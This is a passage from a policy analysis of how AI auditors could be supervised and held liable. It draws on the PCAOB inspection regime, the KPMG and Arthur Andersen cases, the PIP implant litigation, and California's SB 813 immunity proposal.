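Accountants in the United States had licences and professional standards before Enron collapsed, but the large firms mostly reviewed one another's work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for them and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some finished audits, read the working papers and question the auditors.

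In 2024, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% to 20%. These figures probably overstate how often auditors fail, because inspectors mostly choose risky audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But 20% is still a high failure rate for the largest firms in an old profession after two decades of inspections.

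Inspection hasn't solved the problem, but without it investors wouldn't know how large the problem was. Anyone who relies on AI audits today doesn't know how large the problem is with those audits. New York City's hiring audits also looked much better before the State Comptroller rechecked them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with accreditation. The draft Great American AI Act would have given much of this role to the federal testing centre, which would license IVOs, review their results, publish combined findings, and suspend or ban those that broke the rules. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and supports the federal approach, stresses that IVOs would test the models as well as check the developer's paperwork. Anyone inspecting an IVO would therefore have to understand those tests well enough to criticise them.

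Inspecting the auditors' work would take a manageable number of hours, though finding qualified, independent inspectors would be harder. Suppose six frontier developers each have a yearly audit that takes 2,000 hours, and an inspector needs 200 hours per audit to read the evidence and repeat the most important steps. Inspecting all six would take 1,200 hours, less than a year's work for one person. For hiring tools, inspecting a random 100 of 1,000 audits at 20 hours each would take 2,000 hours.

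In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because it had hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. KPMG then revised some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. An AI board would recruit from an even smaller group, so it would need strict rules about staff moving between the board and the audit firms, and should choose which audits to inspect as late as possible.

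Removing an auditor can also do more damage than the supervisor intends. A jury convicted Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Only four large firms remained, and closing another would leave many companies with little choice, so a regulator's threat to do so is hard to believe. With perhaps four capable auditors of frontier AI, a threat to remove one would be even less believable. California would therefore benefit from milder penalties, such as fines, bans on individuals and an order to repeat the audit at the auditor's expense.

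Fines have to be large to deter false reports when detection is unlikely. If a false report earns an auditor $1 million in repeat business and has a 10% chance of discovery, the fine must exceed $10 million before cheating loses money on average. Inspecting every frontier audit would make a much smaller fine equally effective.

A board of this kind should also publish more than the PCAOB does. The PCAOB's inspection reports don't name the companies whose audits were deficient, so an investor can learn that an audit firm did poor work but not for whom. With six developers, readers could probably guess which one was involved, and a developer's customers have a good reason to know. The board would also need some protection from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to another regulator, though the Senate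 left that part out.

### Making certifiers pay for their mistakes

Someone harmed by a product may want to sue whoever certified it, especially if the maker is bankrupt. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the kind it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality management since 1997 and visited regularly, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP's implants.

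PIP went into liquidation, and women sued TÜV Rheinland. One German patient argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't buying enough approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a product might break the rules. The court left the conditions for damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim that year, but a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

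A certifier can therefore follow its procedure and miss a fraud that checking the invoices might have exposed. Larkfield's computing bills could serve the same purpose as those invoices. If the bills show twice as much computing as its declared models could have used, the auditor should ask what the rest was for. The law should also specify which records an auditor must check. The European rules were so vague that courts in two countries reached opposite results over the same company, and neither the certifier nor the patients could predict who would bear the loss. EU law now requires surprise visits to makers of medical devices.

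The threat of damages gives auditors a reason to be careful even when nobody inspects them. But unlimited liability could drive auditors out of a small market. An auditor paid $1 million to examine a frontier model can't cover a $1 billion disaster, and might refuse the work or hedge its conclusions until they are useless. A reasonable compromise would cap liability for negligence at a multiple of the fee, say ten times, with no cap for auditors who knew that a report was false. Patients and job applicants would also need the right to sue, since they have no contract with the auditor.

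### Immunity for certified developers

An early draft of SB 813, from March 2025, took nearly the opposite approach. It would have given developers certified by a designated private body a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. California's Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield". Supporters argue that such protection gives companies a strong reason to accept voluntary outside checks and makes their legal risks easier to predict.

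The main argument against immunity is that it removes the reason to do more than certification requires. Suppose Larkfield could add a safeguard to its health assistant for $2 million that would prevent $5 million in injuries. If Larkfield must pay for those injuries, it will probably buy the safeguard. If the certifier doesn't require the safeguard and the certificate blocks the claims, Larkfield can skip it and save $2 million, while its patients bear the $5 million loss. The committee made the same general point and added that immunity makes injured people bear losses they didn't cause.

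The draft also relied heavily on trust in certifiers. Each would have audited its own independence, and the Attorney General could not have changed a certifier's plan for certifying developers. The Attorney General could have revoked a certifier's designation after a certified system caused significant harm, but the developer could still have used its defence against people already injured. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. Both the Chamber of Commerce and the state's association of consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

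Immunity would be easier to defend if audits were much better. The PCAOB's figures suggest that even well-supervised auditors often fall short, and AI auditors have hardly any supervision yet. A regulator that inspected every certificate and updated its standards quickly could catch most of what a court would otherwise punish. The rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in a later draft was fairer than immunity, but an injured person would still have needed evidence that only the developer had.

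The final law makes such an audit relevant but not conclusive, so its value to Larkfield in court will depend on the report's contents. If a 55-year-old applicant sues over version 4.3 of the CV tool, a favourable conclusion about how version 4.2 treated men and women should count for very little.
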